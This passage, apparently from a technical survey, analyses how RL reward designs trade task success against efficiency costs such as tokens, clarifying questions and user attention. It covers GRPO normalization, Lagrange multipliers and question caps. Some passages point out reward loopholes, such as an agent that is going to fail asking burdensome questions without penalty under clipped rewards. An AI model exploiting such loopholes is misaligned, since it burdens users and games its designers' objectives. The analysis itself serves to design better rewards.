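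*COLLATOR* (2026) avoids both problems. It trains a model to divide tasks among several worker models and gives a bonus for using fewer worker tokens. The bonus is capped, and is smaller when the task remains unsolved, so the model gains less by saving tokens on tasks it fails. Doubling the weight on tokens from 0.75 to 1.5 cut worker tokens by about 30% and changed accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. Doubling it again saved more tokens but reduced accuracy more.

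A designer can also lower the charge on harder requests, using the group's success rate to estimate difficulty. Multiplying λ by the share of attempts that succeed keeps seven eighths of the charge when the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts, and one eighth when it succeeds in only one. In a conversation, though, a low success rate may only mean that the request was vague. The lower charge would then give the assistant more room to reason about what the user might have meant, even though a short question would have settled it.

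## Setting the weight between efficiency and success

The penalty weight λ is the amount of success a designer would give up to reduce the unweighted penalty by one unit, whatever the penalty's shape. An unweighted penalty of 1/λ cancels out a full success. With the old dialogue reward's weight of 0.05 per turn, this happens at 20 turns.

Published weights can be compared only once they are in the same units. For math, Wu and colleagues subtracted 0.0005 from the reward per token when they trained CollabLLM, so 2,000 tokens cancel out a right answer. Zeng and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, which is twenty times as large, but it multiplies an effort score in which 1,024 visible tokens count for only 0.4. Each visible token therefore lowers the reward by about 0.000004, and without the cap it would take 256,000 of them to cancel out a right answer. At an average reading speed, 2,000 tokens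 take about 6 minutes to read and 256,000 take more than 13 hours. Six minutes seems short for a problem that someone is badly stuck on, and 13 hours is far too long. Both groups probably picked a weight that made training work, not one that reflected what a user's time is worth.

### Estimating the weight from people's ratings

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed calculating the weights from user satisfaction, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so. People carry out set tasks with a dialogue system and then rate how satisfied they are. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings:

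performance = a × z(κ) − w₁ × z(c₁) − w₂ × z(c₂) − …

Here κ measures task success, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, and c₁, c₂ and so on are costs such as the number of utterances. The function z subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts success and every cost on the same scale. The regression estimates a and the w's.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable systems. The regression kept only success, with a weight of 0.40, and the number of repair utterances (those that correct misunderstandings), with a weight of 0.78. The table applies the formula to three of the users.

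| User | κ | Repairs | Performance | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 18 | −0.30 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | −0.44 | 1 |

User 1 got exactly the right train but ranks below user 16, who didn't, because user 1 had 12 more repairs. We can compare repairs with κ directly by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of what it multiplies, which is 0.348 for κ and 12.3 for repairs. One repair is then equivalent to losing 0.055 of κ, so about 18 repairs cancel out a complete success.

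This is the only method here that derives the weights from user ratings, and designers don't need to collect more ratings once they have the weights. But Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks. A follow-up study also found that the framework couldn't distinguish between different groups of users, according to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019).

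The regression dropped the number of utterances partly because it was highly correlated with the number of repairs (0.91). This does no harm when the formula only rates finished dialogues, but a system trained on the formula could break the correlation by confirming every detail twice, which would prevent repairs and make calls longer with no penalty for the extra length.

### Standardizing, pricing and sweeping

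Imai and colleagues weight quality and cost equally instead of using the regression. They define a session's productivity as z(quality) − z(cost), standardizing both within each task because quality scoring and typical duration vary by task.

Equal weights still set an exchange rate, because they treat one standard deviation of cost as worth one standard deviation of quality. In raw units, λ is therefore the spread of quality divided by the spread of cost. Suppose quality scores have a standard deviation of half a point and token counts have a standard deviation of 4,000. A point of quality is then worth 8,000 tokens. If a more varied group of users doubles the spread of quality, a point is worth only 4,000 tokens, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A few very long sessions also widen the spread of cost, which lowers the penalty on every token. Imai and colleagues report that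 their main findings held when they varied the weight, which is reassuring for comparing finished sessions but less so for training.

A more direct method prices everything in money. Suppose a user's time is worth $30 an hour, and a success is worth $10 because the task would take the user 20 minutes without help. Dividing each cost by $10 gives its weight. The table assumes that the user reads 238 words per minute and composes 19, and that computing costs $2.50 per million tokens, Cursor's price for Composer 2.5.

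| 1,000 tokens that … | Cost | Weight if success is worth $10 | Weight if success is worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user reads | $1.58 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| the user types | $19.74 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| the assistant generates | $0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |

The value of a success is the hardest figure to estimate. For a cover letter, it may be fair to count the twenty minutes the user saves, but a mistake on a tax form can lose the user far more than the saved time was worth. A designer who can't estimate the value can still calculate what it would have to be for a given charge to break even. Pricing users' time by their wages would make an assistant try harder to save a surgeon's time than a student's, which many designers wouldn't want.

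Designers can also choose a weight empirically by training one policy at each of several weights, plotting success against user effort or token use, and picking the tradeoff they prefer. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two penalty weights on the tokens that a math model writes after it has reached its answer. The smaller weight, 0.0002 per token, improved accuracy by 4.0% more than a weight of 0.0005 but shortened answers by 4.4% less.

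A sweep of weights can mislead if its range is too narrow. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a math model one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard benchmark by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that staying short is much easier to learn than getting the answer right, so the model learns to be short first at almost any weight. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the share rose steadily as the weight fell.

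Comparing trained policies also shows whether training made the trade-off the designer specified. On coding, Zeng and colleagues' charge shortened the average conversation by 0.4 turns and 67 visible tokens. By their formula, that saving is worth about 0.08 percentage points of the test score. The score was 3.4 points lower with the charge than without it, about forty times as much. Sampling error could explain the whole loss, but there is reason to expect GRPO to produce this kind of gap between the specified and actual trade-offs.

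### What GRPO does to the weight

In the cover-letter example, the weight canceled out when both conversations succeeded and mattered again once a third one failed. For the general case, write s for success, c for cost, σ for a standard deviation within the group, and cov for the covariance of success and cost. Adapted from a formula in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, GRPO's score for conversation i is

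score = [(sᵢ − mean s) − λ(cᵢ − mean c)] / √(σₛ² + λ²σ꜀² − 2λ cov)

If every conversation succeeds, the success terms and the covariance are all zero. What remains is −λ(cᵢ − mean c) / λσ꜀, and λ cancels:

score = −(cᵢ − mean c) / σ꜀

Chang and colleagues derive the same result and note one exception. Training code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so an extremely small weight does shrink the scores. Zeng and colleagues use a constant of 0.000001. If costs have a standard deviation of 0.2, λ would have to fall to 0.000005 before the constant halved the scores.

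If some conversations fail, differences in success make up most of the denominator. With binary success, σₛ is between 0.35 and 0.53 in a group of eight that contains both successes and failures, so cost differences have almost no effect when λ is small. The table shows a group of eight conversations with costs from 0.2 to 0.8, a mean cost of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In the three right-hand columns, one conversation that cost 0.5 fails.

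| λ | All succeed: cheapest | All succeed: most costly | One fails: cheapest success | One fails: most costly success | One fails: the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0.36 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | −2.47 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 1.05 | −0.43 | −2.15 |

At λ = 0.01, the successes with the smallest and largest charges are 3 points apart when every conversation in the group succeeds, and 0.017 apart when one fails. A small weight therefore matters mainly in groups where every conversation succeeds, and these become more common as the assistant improves. If each conversation succeeds half the time, only 0.4% of groups of eight are all successes. At a success rate of 90% the figure is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. A charge that had almost no effect early in training can therefore drive most of the updates later, even at the same weight.

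This can reverse the tradeoff the designer intended. Suppose a careful way of working has an efficiency penalty of 0.6 and always succeeds, while a quick way has a penalty of 0.4 and fails 2% of the time. At λ = 0.01, the careful way has the higher average reward, 0.994 versus 0.976. If each group contains four conversations of each kind, nothing fails in 92% of groups, and in those each quick conversation scores 0.94 and each careful one −0.94. In nearly all the other groups, a single failure pulls the quick conversations' average down to −0.35. The quick way averages 0.84 over all groups, so training favors it. With this mix, training would favor the quick way until it failed about a quarter of the time, even though at λ = 0.01 its lower penalty makes up for a failure rate of only 0.2%.

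Graded success scores, such as the share of tests passed, tie less often, so the cancellation is usually partial. The charge then has more influence as the spread in success scores shrinks toward λσ꜀.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a result that fits this pattern. One method it compared penalized the length of correct answers with a weight of 0.01. On an easier math benchmark, that method's answers averaged 1,349 tokens with 76.0% accuracy, compared with 5,788 tokens and 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. On a harder benchmark, length fell only from 12,885 tokens to 9,544, and accuracy hardly changed. Easy problems produce more groups in which every answer is correct, and in those groups the weight cancels out. But this penalty also measures each answer's length against the group's average and spread, so it stays strong even when the answers are nearly the same length. The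 paper attributes the accuracy loss to the design of the penalty.

The weight also cancels in groups where every conversation fails, so even a tiny penalty on failures can have a large effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, gave a small math model a bonus for short correct answers and a penalty for long wrong ones. With a weight of 0.01 on the wrong answers, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.4% within 800 steps, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to about 1,000. Training also collapsed at weights of 0.05 and 0.10. Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse nearly inevitable.

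Their sweep supports this only weakly. One of the two runs with no penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, at about the same step as the run with a weight of 0.01, and the run with the largest weight went longest without collapsing. The bonus for short correct answers seems able to cause a collapse by itself.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* avoids penalizing failed answers for length by multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer, instead of subtracting a penalty. A failed answer earns 0 at any length, so a group of only failed answers doesn't push the model to be brief. This version scored 88.7% on the easier benchmark with 2,405 tokens per answer. On the harder one, it scored 44.0% with 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO.

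### Variants that treat the standard deviation differently

A designer who copies a weight from a paper needs to know how that paper's training code handles the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular methods on this point. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, note that DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, used the same variant, and Cursor also dropped the division for Composer 2. DAPO skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then applies the weights.

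| Treatment | Method | Force of the charge when a whole group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | GRPO | Full, at almost any weight |
| Don't divide | Dr. GRPO, DeepSeek-V3.2, Composer 2 | Proportional to the weight |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | TRiMS | Proportional to the weight, but growing as failures become rare |
| Skip the group | DAPO | None |
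| Normalize success and cost separately | GDPO | Proportional to the weight, with cost in standard deviations |

Without the division, the successes with the smallest and largest penalties in the group of eight differ by 0.006 at λ = 0.01 whether or not another conversation fails, so the weight has the effect the designer chose.

Dropping the division also removes a source of noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two conversations per group, dividing keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. If both conversations succeed and one is three tokens shorter because the simulated user happened to be terse, the shorter one scores as high as if it had saved the user an hour. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely graded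 and noisy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender in which dividing could magnify a single person's vote up to fortyfold. One of its models became unstable in training, but another trained normally after the researchers added a length control, so the paper treats the fortyfold figure as a worst case.

Without the division, however, a small reward can lose its effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time over five runs, and accuracy was about a point lower. They attribute this to unstable training. The model may also have learned the format mainly from groups of responses that tied on correctness, where the division scaled up the small format reward.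 An efficiency charge of 0.01 could lose its effect in the same way, so a designer who drops the division will probably need a larger weight.

DAPO's solution has a different drawback. It removes the groups in which the weight cancels, but those come from requests the assistant handles reliably, where trimming would often be safest. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO needed 600 steps to make answers as short as DAPO made them in 50. They attribute the difference to DAPO's separate penalty for overlong answers, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing groups.

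### Clipping the total reward

Limiting the total reward can also cancel a penalty. Sun and colleagues add PPP's scores for task success, effort and preferences, then clip the sum to between 0 and 1. The table omits the preference score.

| Run | Total | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, only low-effort questions | 1.05 | 1 |
| Full success, one medium-effort question | 0.90 | 0.90 |
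| Full success, three high-effort questions | −0.50 | 0 |
| Failure, only low-effort questions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failure, one medium-effort question | −0.10 | 0 |
| Failure, three high-effort questions | −1.50 | 0 |

Penalties disappear when the task reward is zero, so an agent that is going to fail anyway can ask any number of burdensome questions without losing reward. The agent receives the bonus only when its run is less than perfect. A full success after three high-effort questions earns 0, the same as the worst possible failure and less than a failure with only low-effort questions.

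With GRPO, this effect can give a failed run the same score as a successful one. Suppose all eight web-research runs in a group give a wrong answer. Seven asked the user a medium-effort question and earn 0, while one asked a low-effort question and earns 0.05. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives that one run a score of 2.47, the same as a lone success among seven failures would get.

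Sun and colleagues' published formula clips only the individual reward, not the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to normalize it. If penalties outweighed bonuses in a group of failed runs, the mean would be negative and every run would score above average, even the most burdensome. Their code may well clip the rewards before averaging them, in which case the agent would learn nothing from a group where every run failed with penalties. To make penalties count in failed runs, a designer can lower the floor or clip the effort score separately before adding it to the task reward.

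### Giving the weight to the assistant

All these methods settle on one weight for everyone, but someone who is driving may not be able to listen to a long answer, while someone at a desk may prefer it to another question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model that receives the weights as part of its instructions and adapts to them. The reward is

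reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words

where accuracy, from 0 to 100, is the word overlap between the user's final answer and the correct one, and words are those in the assistant's final answer. The assistant can answer directly, answer several readings of the request at once, or first ask a clarifying question, with a limit of one. At α = 20, a question is worth asking only if it raises expected accuracy by more than 20 points. At β = 5, every answer of more than 20 words has a negative reward.

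During training, each conversation uses an α of 0, 2 or 20 and a β of 0.1, 0.7 or 5. For each request and pair of weights, Berant and colleagues find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the possible meanings of the request. They average over meanings because a guess that happens to be right would otherwise look like a good strategy. They then train the model to imitate the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeat the process three times. This method compares rewards directly, so the weight doesn't cancel. With GRPO's division, the scores for a request that the assistant always handles wouldn't depend on the stated weight, so the model would learn little about the weight's importance there.

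The trained model was Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions with several possible meanings, it asked for clarification less often as the penalty for asking increased. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given instructions but not trained this way, asked more often as the penalty increased.

| Share of conversations with a question | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
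| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructed | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash responded in the right direction but too often gave several answers at once. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle such instructions better.

On ambiguous questions, the trained model earned an average reward of 6.6, compared with 1.3 for always answering directly and −34.5 for the untrained Gemma model with the same weights in its instructions. Choosing the best actions in hindsight would have earned 15.8. At weights not used in training, the trained model asked questions at rates between those at the neighboring trained weights.

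The model was much less reliable on individual requests. When α rose from 0 to 20 and the best choice changed, the model made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on a set of questions about financial documents. When β rose from 0.1 to 5, it did so only 9% and 14% of the time, respectively. Berant and colleagues suspect that the original model wrote better clarifying questions than multi-part answers, so the model had better examples of questions to learn from.

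In these tests, the researchers supplied α and β. Few users could say how many points of accuracy they would give up to be asked one fewer question, so a product would need to offer a simple setting such as "ask me less" or infer the weights from users' behavior. Berant and colleagues leave inferring the weights to future work.

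## Using limits in place of weights

A designer who can't say how many percentage points of success a question is worth may still know that few users will answer ten of them. A constrained formulation makes use of that kind of knowledge. The designer sets a limit on one quantity and trains the assistant to do as well as possible on the other. There are two versions:

- maximize average success while average cost stays at or below a limit B
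- minimize average cost while average success stays at or above a floor C

A limit on tokens or user effort suits an operator who has a fixed computing budget or has promised customers short calls. A minimum level of accuracy suits a product such as a tax assistant, where the designer wants at least 95% of returns to be right before trying to save the customer's time. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses a constrained formulation for customer-service dialogue, and several other groups have used one to limit questions or tokens.

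### How the multiplier works

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so researchers usually turn the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. For the first version, the quantity to maximize is

average success − λ × (average cost − B)

Training alternates between two steps. One step holds λ fixed and updates the assistant as usual. The other measures the average cost of the latest conversations and adjusts λ:

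λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − B))

Here η is a step size. When conversations exceed the limit, λ rises, which strengthens the assistant's incentive to economize. When they stay under the limit, λ falls, but not below zero, because a negative weight would reward the assistant for wasting effort.

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a coding assistant this way with η = 0.1. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.75 questions per conversation and λ starts at zero. Three updates might go like this:

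| Average questions in the latest batch | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.1 × 0.40 = +0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.20 = +0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 0.1 × −0.10 = −0.01 | 0.05 |

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots the same rise and fall in a run that limited harmfulness. If λ settles above zero, the average of the limited quantity must equal the limit, because otherwise λ would still be changing. If λ settles at zero, the assistant stays within the limit without a penalty.

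At any fixed λ, the term λ × B is a constant, so the policy that maximizes this formula also maximizes success − λ × cost. Training with a multiplier is therefore scalar weighting with a weight that is adjusted automatically, and the designer chooses a limit instead of the weight. From a limit of 0.75 questions, the designer can predict how many questions the assistant will ask, provided that training works, but not how much success will be lost to the limit. The designer can't make that prediction from a weight of 0.05 per question, and the number of questions that results from the weight varies with the task and the model.

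The final value of λ can supply that. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that searches networks of facts under limits on tokens and delay. It treats the multiplier as a shadow price, meaning the accuracy that one more unit of budget would add. If λ settles at 0.05, raising the limit by a tenth of a question should add about half a percentage point of success. A designer who thinks that gain justifies the extra questions should raise the limit. This reading requires λ to multiply the raw cost. Rajput and Vogelstein first rescale success and question counts to the same spread, so their multiplier compares standard deviations rather than raw units.

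### Limits on the average and on every conversation

Suppose three policies ask one, three and five questions in every conversation. Success could follow the pattern below if an insurance claim needs five details and knowing three is little better than knowing one. The last three columns show success − λ × questions.

| Questions | Success | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.075 | λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
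| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.455 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.15 |

No weight λ makes the three-question policy the best choice. The five-question policy beats it whenever λ is below 0.11, and the one-question policy beats it whenever λ is above 0.04, so at least one of them is always better. As λ rises past 0.075, the best choice changes from five questions to one.

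Limiting the average to three questions doesn't select the middle policy either. If half the conversations use the one-question policy and half use the five-question policy, the average is three questions and success is 75%, compared with 68% for the middle policy.

Training with a multiplier may not settle on that mixture. Suppose λ is 0.07 and η is 0.01. The five-question policy is best, its cost is 2 above the limit, and λ rises to 0.09. Now the one-question policy is best, its cost is 2 below the limit, and λ falls back to 0.07. Training alternates between the two policies, so whenever the designer stops it, the assistant asks either one question or five. A real model changes gradually and can behave randomly, so the swings should be milder, but the designer still has to check the final model against the limit.

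A cap of three questions in every conversation gives a different answer. It rules out the five-question policy and the mixture, in which half of the users answer five questions, so the three-question policy becomes the best choice. Its success rate is 7 percentage points lower than the mixture's, but nobody has to answer more than three questions. A limit on the average suits an operator's computing bill, which depends on the total. It suits user effort less well, because one user's short conversation doesn't make up for another's long one.

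Training methods mostly limit the average response length because that is easier than limiting every response. *Leash* (2025) starts with a limit on each response, which reinforcement learning can't readily enforce, and replaces it with a limit on the average. An average also lets hard tasks take longer than easy ones, which is why Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose it for mathematics problems in *LACONIC*.

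An option in between is to cap how often conversations exceed their limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) aim for at most 5% of attempts over the limit. They train one agent on several limits and apply the 5% to each limit separately. Otherwise, the agent could regularly exceed tight limits and make up for it by staying within generous ones.

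### Capping questions at run time

Software outside the model can enforce a strict cap by blocking further questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by capping interruptions at one, two or three messages containing optional requests. They did not use the caps in training, but stated them in the instructions to existing models. When an agent reached its cap, the software blocked further optional questions and sent the agent an instruction to proceed with what it had.

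Zhang and colleagues ran eight models three times each on 382 tasks in four customer-service domains. The table compares each cap with unlimited questions. It uses the user-attention cost described earlier, which is higher for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking.

| Cap | Attention cost saved | Task reward (0–100) | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
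|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| No optional questions | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

The last column measures the loss from a cap better than the share of total reward does, because agents that asked no optional questions already earned 72% of the total. Questions added only 14 points, and a cap of one removed about half of that gain. The savings from the caps fall to between 17% and 38% if exchanges that company policy requires are also charged 1 unit each.

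The averages combine very different results across tasks. In the online store, a single message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can state several requirements in one reply. In the other three domains, it kept only 20% to 35%. A cap of three raised the attention cost in the store by 10%. A cap can't make an agent ask more, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the instructions, which mentioned an allowance that the agents then used.

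The agents asked about 2.1 separate questions per message under a cap of one, only slightly more than the 1.9 they asked without a cap. An assistant trained under the same cap would probably ask more per message than these agents did.

### The break-even valuation

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much a user values their attention. Zhang and colleagues calculate a break-even valuation by dividing the reward lost under a cap by the attention saved. The average session takes 4.42 units of attention without a cap and 2.84 with a cap of three. That cap saves 1.58 units and lowers reward by 0.028 (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the break-even valuation is 0.018 per unit. It is also 0.018 for a cap of two, and 0.022 for a cap of one. A user who would give up more than about 0.02 of reward to save one unit of attention is better off with a cap.

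Agents with no message limit sent 0.94 more messages per session than agents capped at three, and gained about 3 points per extra message. If a full success is worth $10 and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, 3 points are worth 30 cents, or 36 seconds. The cap is therefore worthwhile for users who take more than 36 seconds to deal with an extra question.

For an operator who must choose one setting for all eight models, having no cap is best at 0.01 per unit, the lowest of the five valuations that Zhang and colleagues compare. A cap of two is best at 0.02 and 0.03, and a cap of one is best at 0.05 and 0.1. A cap of three is never best, like the middle policy in the example, although here the margin is very small.

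Different models also need different caps. Under a cap of three questions, Grok-4.3 lost 7.8 points and saved more than half of its attention cost. GPT-6-Astra lost 0.1 points and saved 13%, since it rarely needed more than three. On the telephone company's tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At a valuation of 0.03, the best cap was three for GPT-6-Astra, two for Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five. The larger caps suited the models that asked useful questions, and a designer can't identify those models by how often they ask.

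Telling agents to ask sparingly, without enforcing a limit, worked poorly. It reduced demands on users' attention by 16% and lowered reward by 2.4 points, while a cap of three reduced those demands by 36% and lowered reward by 2.8 points. With the instruction, agents asked somewhat less but gained about as much reward per unit of attention as before, so their asking was no more effective.

### Choosing which questions to spend

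A cap limits the number of questions but doesn't help the agent choose them. Zhang and colleagues' memory-guided review, the check that wrongly blocked questions in the online store, is meant to help with that choice. The reviewer is a second call to the same model. It receives a word-for-word record of the user's earlier replies and a summary of what the agent has found, and it can approve a question, block it, or replace it with a better one.

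At the same cap, review reduced the attention cost by a further 13% and the reward by 0.8 points. Most of the reduction in attention cost came from asking 11% fewer questions. Review removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or below out of 10 for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. The reviewed agents earned about the same reward as capped agents with the same attention cost (a difference of 0.2 points, 95% interval −0.4 to 0.8).

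Without the memory, the reviewer saw only recent messages and removed good and bad questions at similar rates. Both reward and question value were lower than for capped agents that used the same amount of user attention. Another method, which picked the question expected to narrow down the user's needs the most, did even worse, scoring 4.6 points lower than the plain cap for the same amount of attention in tests on three GPT models.

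Review and record-keeping add about 8 seconds of model time per session and prevent about 0.15 questions, so a user watching the screen waits about 53 seconds for each question avoided. Most questions in these tests would probably take less time to answer. Review makes more sense when the user has left the agent to work and an interruption is worse than a delay.

The benefit of review also depends on how readily the simulated customers give details. With GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one, review raised reward by 11.7 points when customers gave details only on request. Under the benchmark's original instructions, which made customers more forthcoming, review lowered reward by 2.5 points. The caps themselves saved attention with both kinds of customer. They did less well on research tasks where the user held clues to the answer. There, caps of one to eight questions saved an average of 16% of the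 user's attention but lost 3.1 points, too much to be worthwhile at a valuation of 0.03.

### Training an assistant to stay within a question limit

Rajput and Vogelstein trained an assistant with a limit on how many questions it could ask. The assistant, a 7-billion-parameter model, receives programming problems whose descriptions are ambiguous, contradictory or cut short. It can ask questions of a simulated user who has the full description, or submit a program. The limit applies to individual questions, not messages. The researchers tested three limits, with two training runs at each that differed only in the random seed.

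| Limit on average questions | Questions asked in testing | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | About 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a limit of 0.75, both runs passed more tests than the untrained model while asking fewer questions. For example, one problem's description broke off before saying what to do with a list of numbers. The untrained model asked what should happen if the list was empty, got no useful information and failed. An assistant trained with a limit of 1 asked what the task was and solved it.

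The limit probably contributed little to the higher scores. At limits of 1.5 and 2, the multiplier stayed near zero throughout training, so the assistant was in effect trained on success alone, and it still did better than the untrained model. Training taught it to write better programs and ask better questions, while the limit mainly determined how many questions it asked. The experiment also didn't test a fixed weight, so it doesn't show that an adjustable one is better. With a limit, a designer doesn't have to search for the right weight but still has to train a separate assistant for each limit, which took about 11 hours per run on two GPUs.

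The training was not very stable. Two runs with a limit of 0.5 differed by 3.6 percentage points, more than the difference between the limits of 0.75 and 1. Rajput and Vogelstein suspect that small batches were the cause. Each update to λ used 32 conversations. Given the spread of question counts they report in testing, chance alone would typically move a batch's average by about 0.1 questions. Tight limits failed. The run with a limit of zero never met it, and the run with a limit of 0.25 met it on 52 validation problems but averaged 0.42 questions in testing.

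### Training under a token limit

Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a multiplier to limit the average length of answers to mathematics problems. In their first attempts, the model collapsed to extremely short answers. The ordinary formula rewards every token saved, even in an answer far below the limit, for as long as λ is above zero. They replaced the cost with

cost = max(0, (length − B) / B)

With the limit B set at 2,000 tokens, a 3,000-token answer gets a penalty of 0.5, while answers of 1,500 and 500 tokens get none. The penalty is multiplied by a weight, λ, which is capped so that a correct answer of the maximum length never scores below a short wrong one. With a limit of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1,500/2,500, or 0.6. The longest possible answer has a penalty of about 1.67 before weighting, so it loses at most 1 point, the value of being correct.

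The table shows their results for a small reasoning model, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Success only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed weight on length | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| Cutoff shortened in stages | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| Multiplier, limit of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

The multiplier scored 3.1 percentage points higher than the fixed weight with 25% fewer tokens. On a second model, it scored 1.1 points higher with 33% fewer. The table has only one fixed-weight setting, though, and a different weight might have come closer. The multiplier's answers also exceeded the limit in testing, where the maximum length was 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and averaged 3,976 tokens on the hardest set of problems. A limit on the average applies only to the mix of tasks used in training, so an assistant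 that later receives harder requests will exceed it.

The multiplier λ may also give less fine control than it seems to. Liu, Zhao and colleagues use GRPO and keep its division by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight when every answer in a group is correct. In those groups, any λ clearly above zero pushes against answers over the limit with the same strength.

### Ten ways to teach a limit

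Lamb and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of adjustable and fixed penalties. They trained agents to carry out errands in simulated apps and to navigate a grid world, with limits on steps, tokens or calls to the apps. These are operator costs, since the agent never consults a user. Each agent sees its limit and how much of it remains, and the same agent handles many limits, including some it didn't see in training. At every limit, the researchers measured the share of tasks each agent solved without going over, then calculated how far that share fell below the best method's.

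| Rule for attempts over the limit | Average gap to the best method (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adjustable charge for going over, plus a fixed charge for how far | 2.9 |
| Reward is 0 | 3.3 |
| Fixed charge on all spending, from the first step | 3.8 |
| Fixed charge that rises along a curve past the limit | 3.8 |
| Success is worth less the further over; failure earns 0 | 4.3 |
| Fixed charge along a similar curve that starts below the limit | 4.3 |
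| Reward is −1 | 6.0 |
| Adjustable charge for going over, alone | 7.5 |
| Attempt stops at the limit | 7.6 |
| Fixed charge for how far over, alone | 14.0 |

The best method included an adjustable charge, but that charge did poorly by itself, probably because it treats every violation alike. When all attempts at a task exceed the limit, as often happens early in training under a tight limit, the charge lowers every reward by the same amount and doesn't affect which attempt scores best. Adding a charge based on the size of the excess distinguishes small violations from large ones. The combination beat the simplest rule, which gives no reward to attempts that exceed the limit, by only 0.4 points, and most methods had a single training run, so the order of the top methods could easily change if the runs were repeated.

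Letting attempts continue past the limit during training worked better than stopping them there, even though the overlong attempts received no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from overlong attempts scoring lower than shorter ones. But no method always stayed within its limit, and they advise anyone with a strict limit to also enforce it from outside the agent.

### Success floors

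Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, worked on the reverse problem, making answers as short as possible while accuracy stays at or above a floor. The multiplier now belongs to success and rises when success falls short:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − average success))

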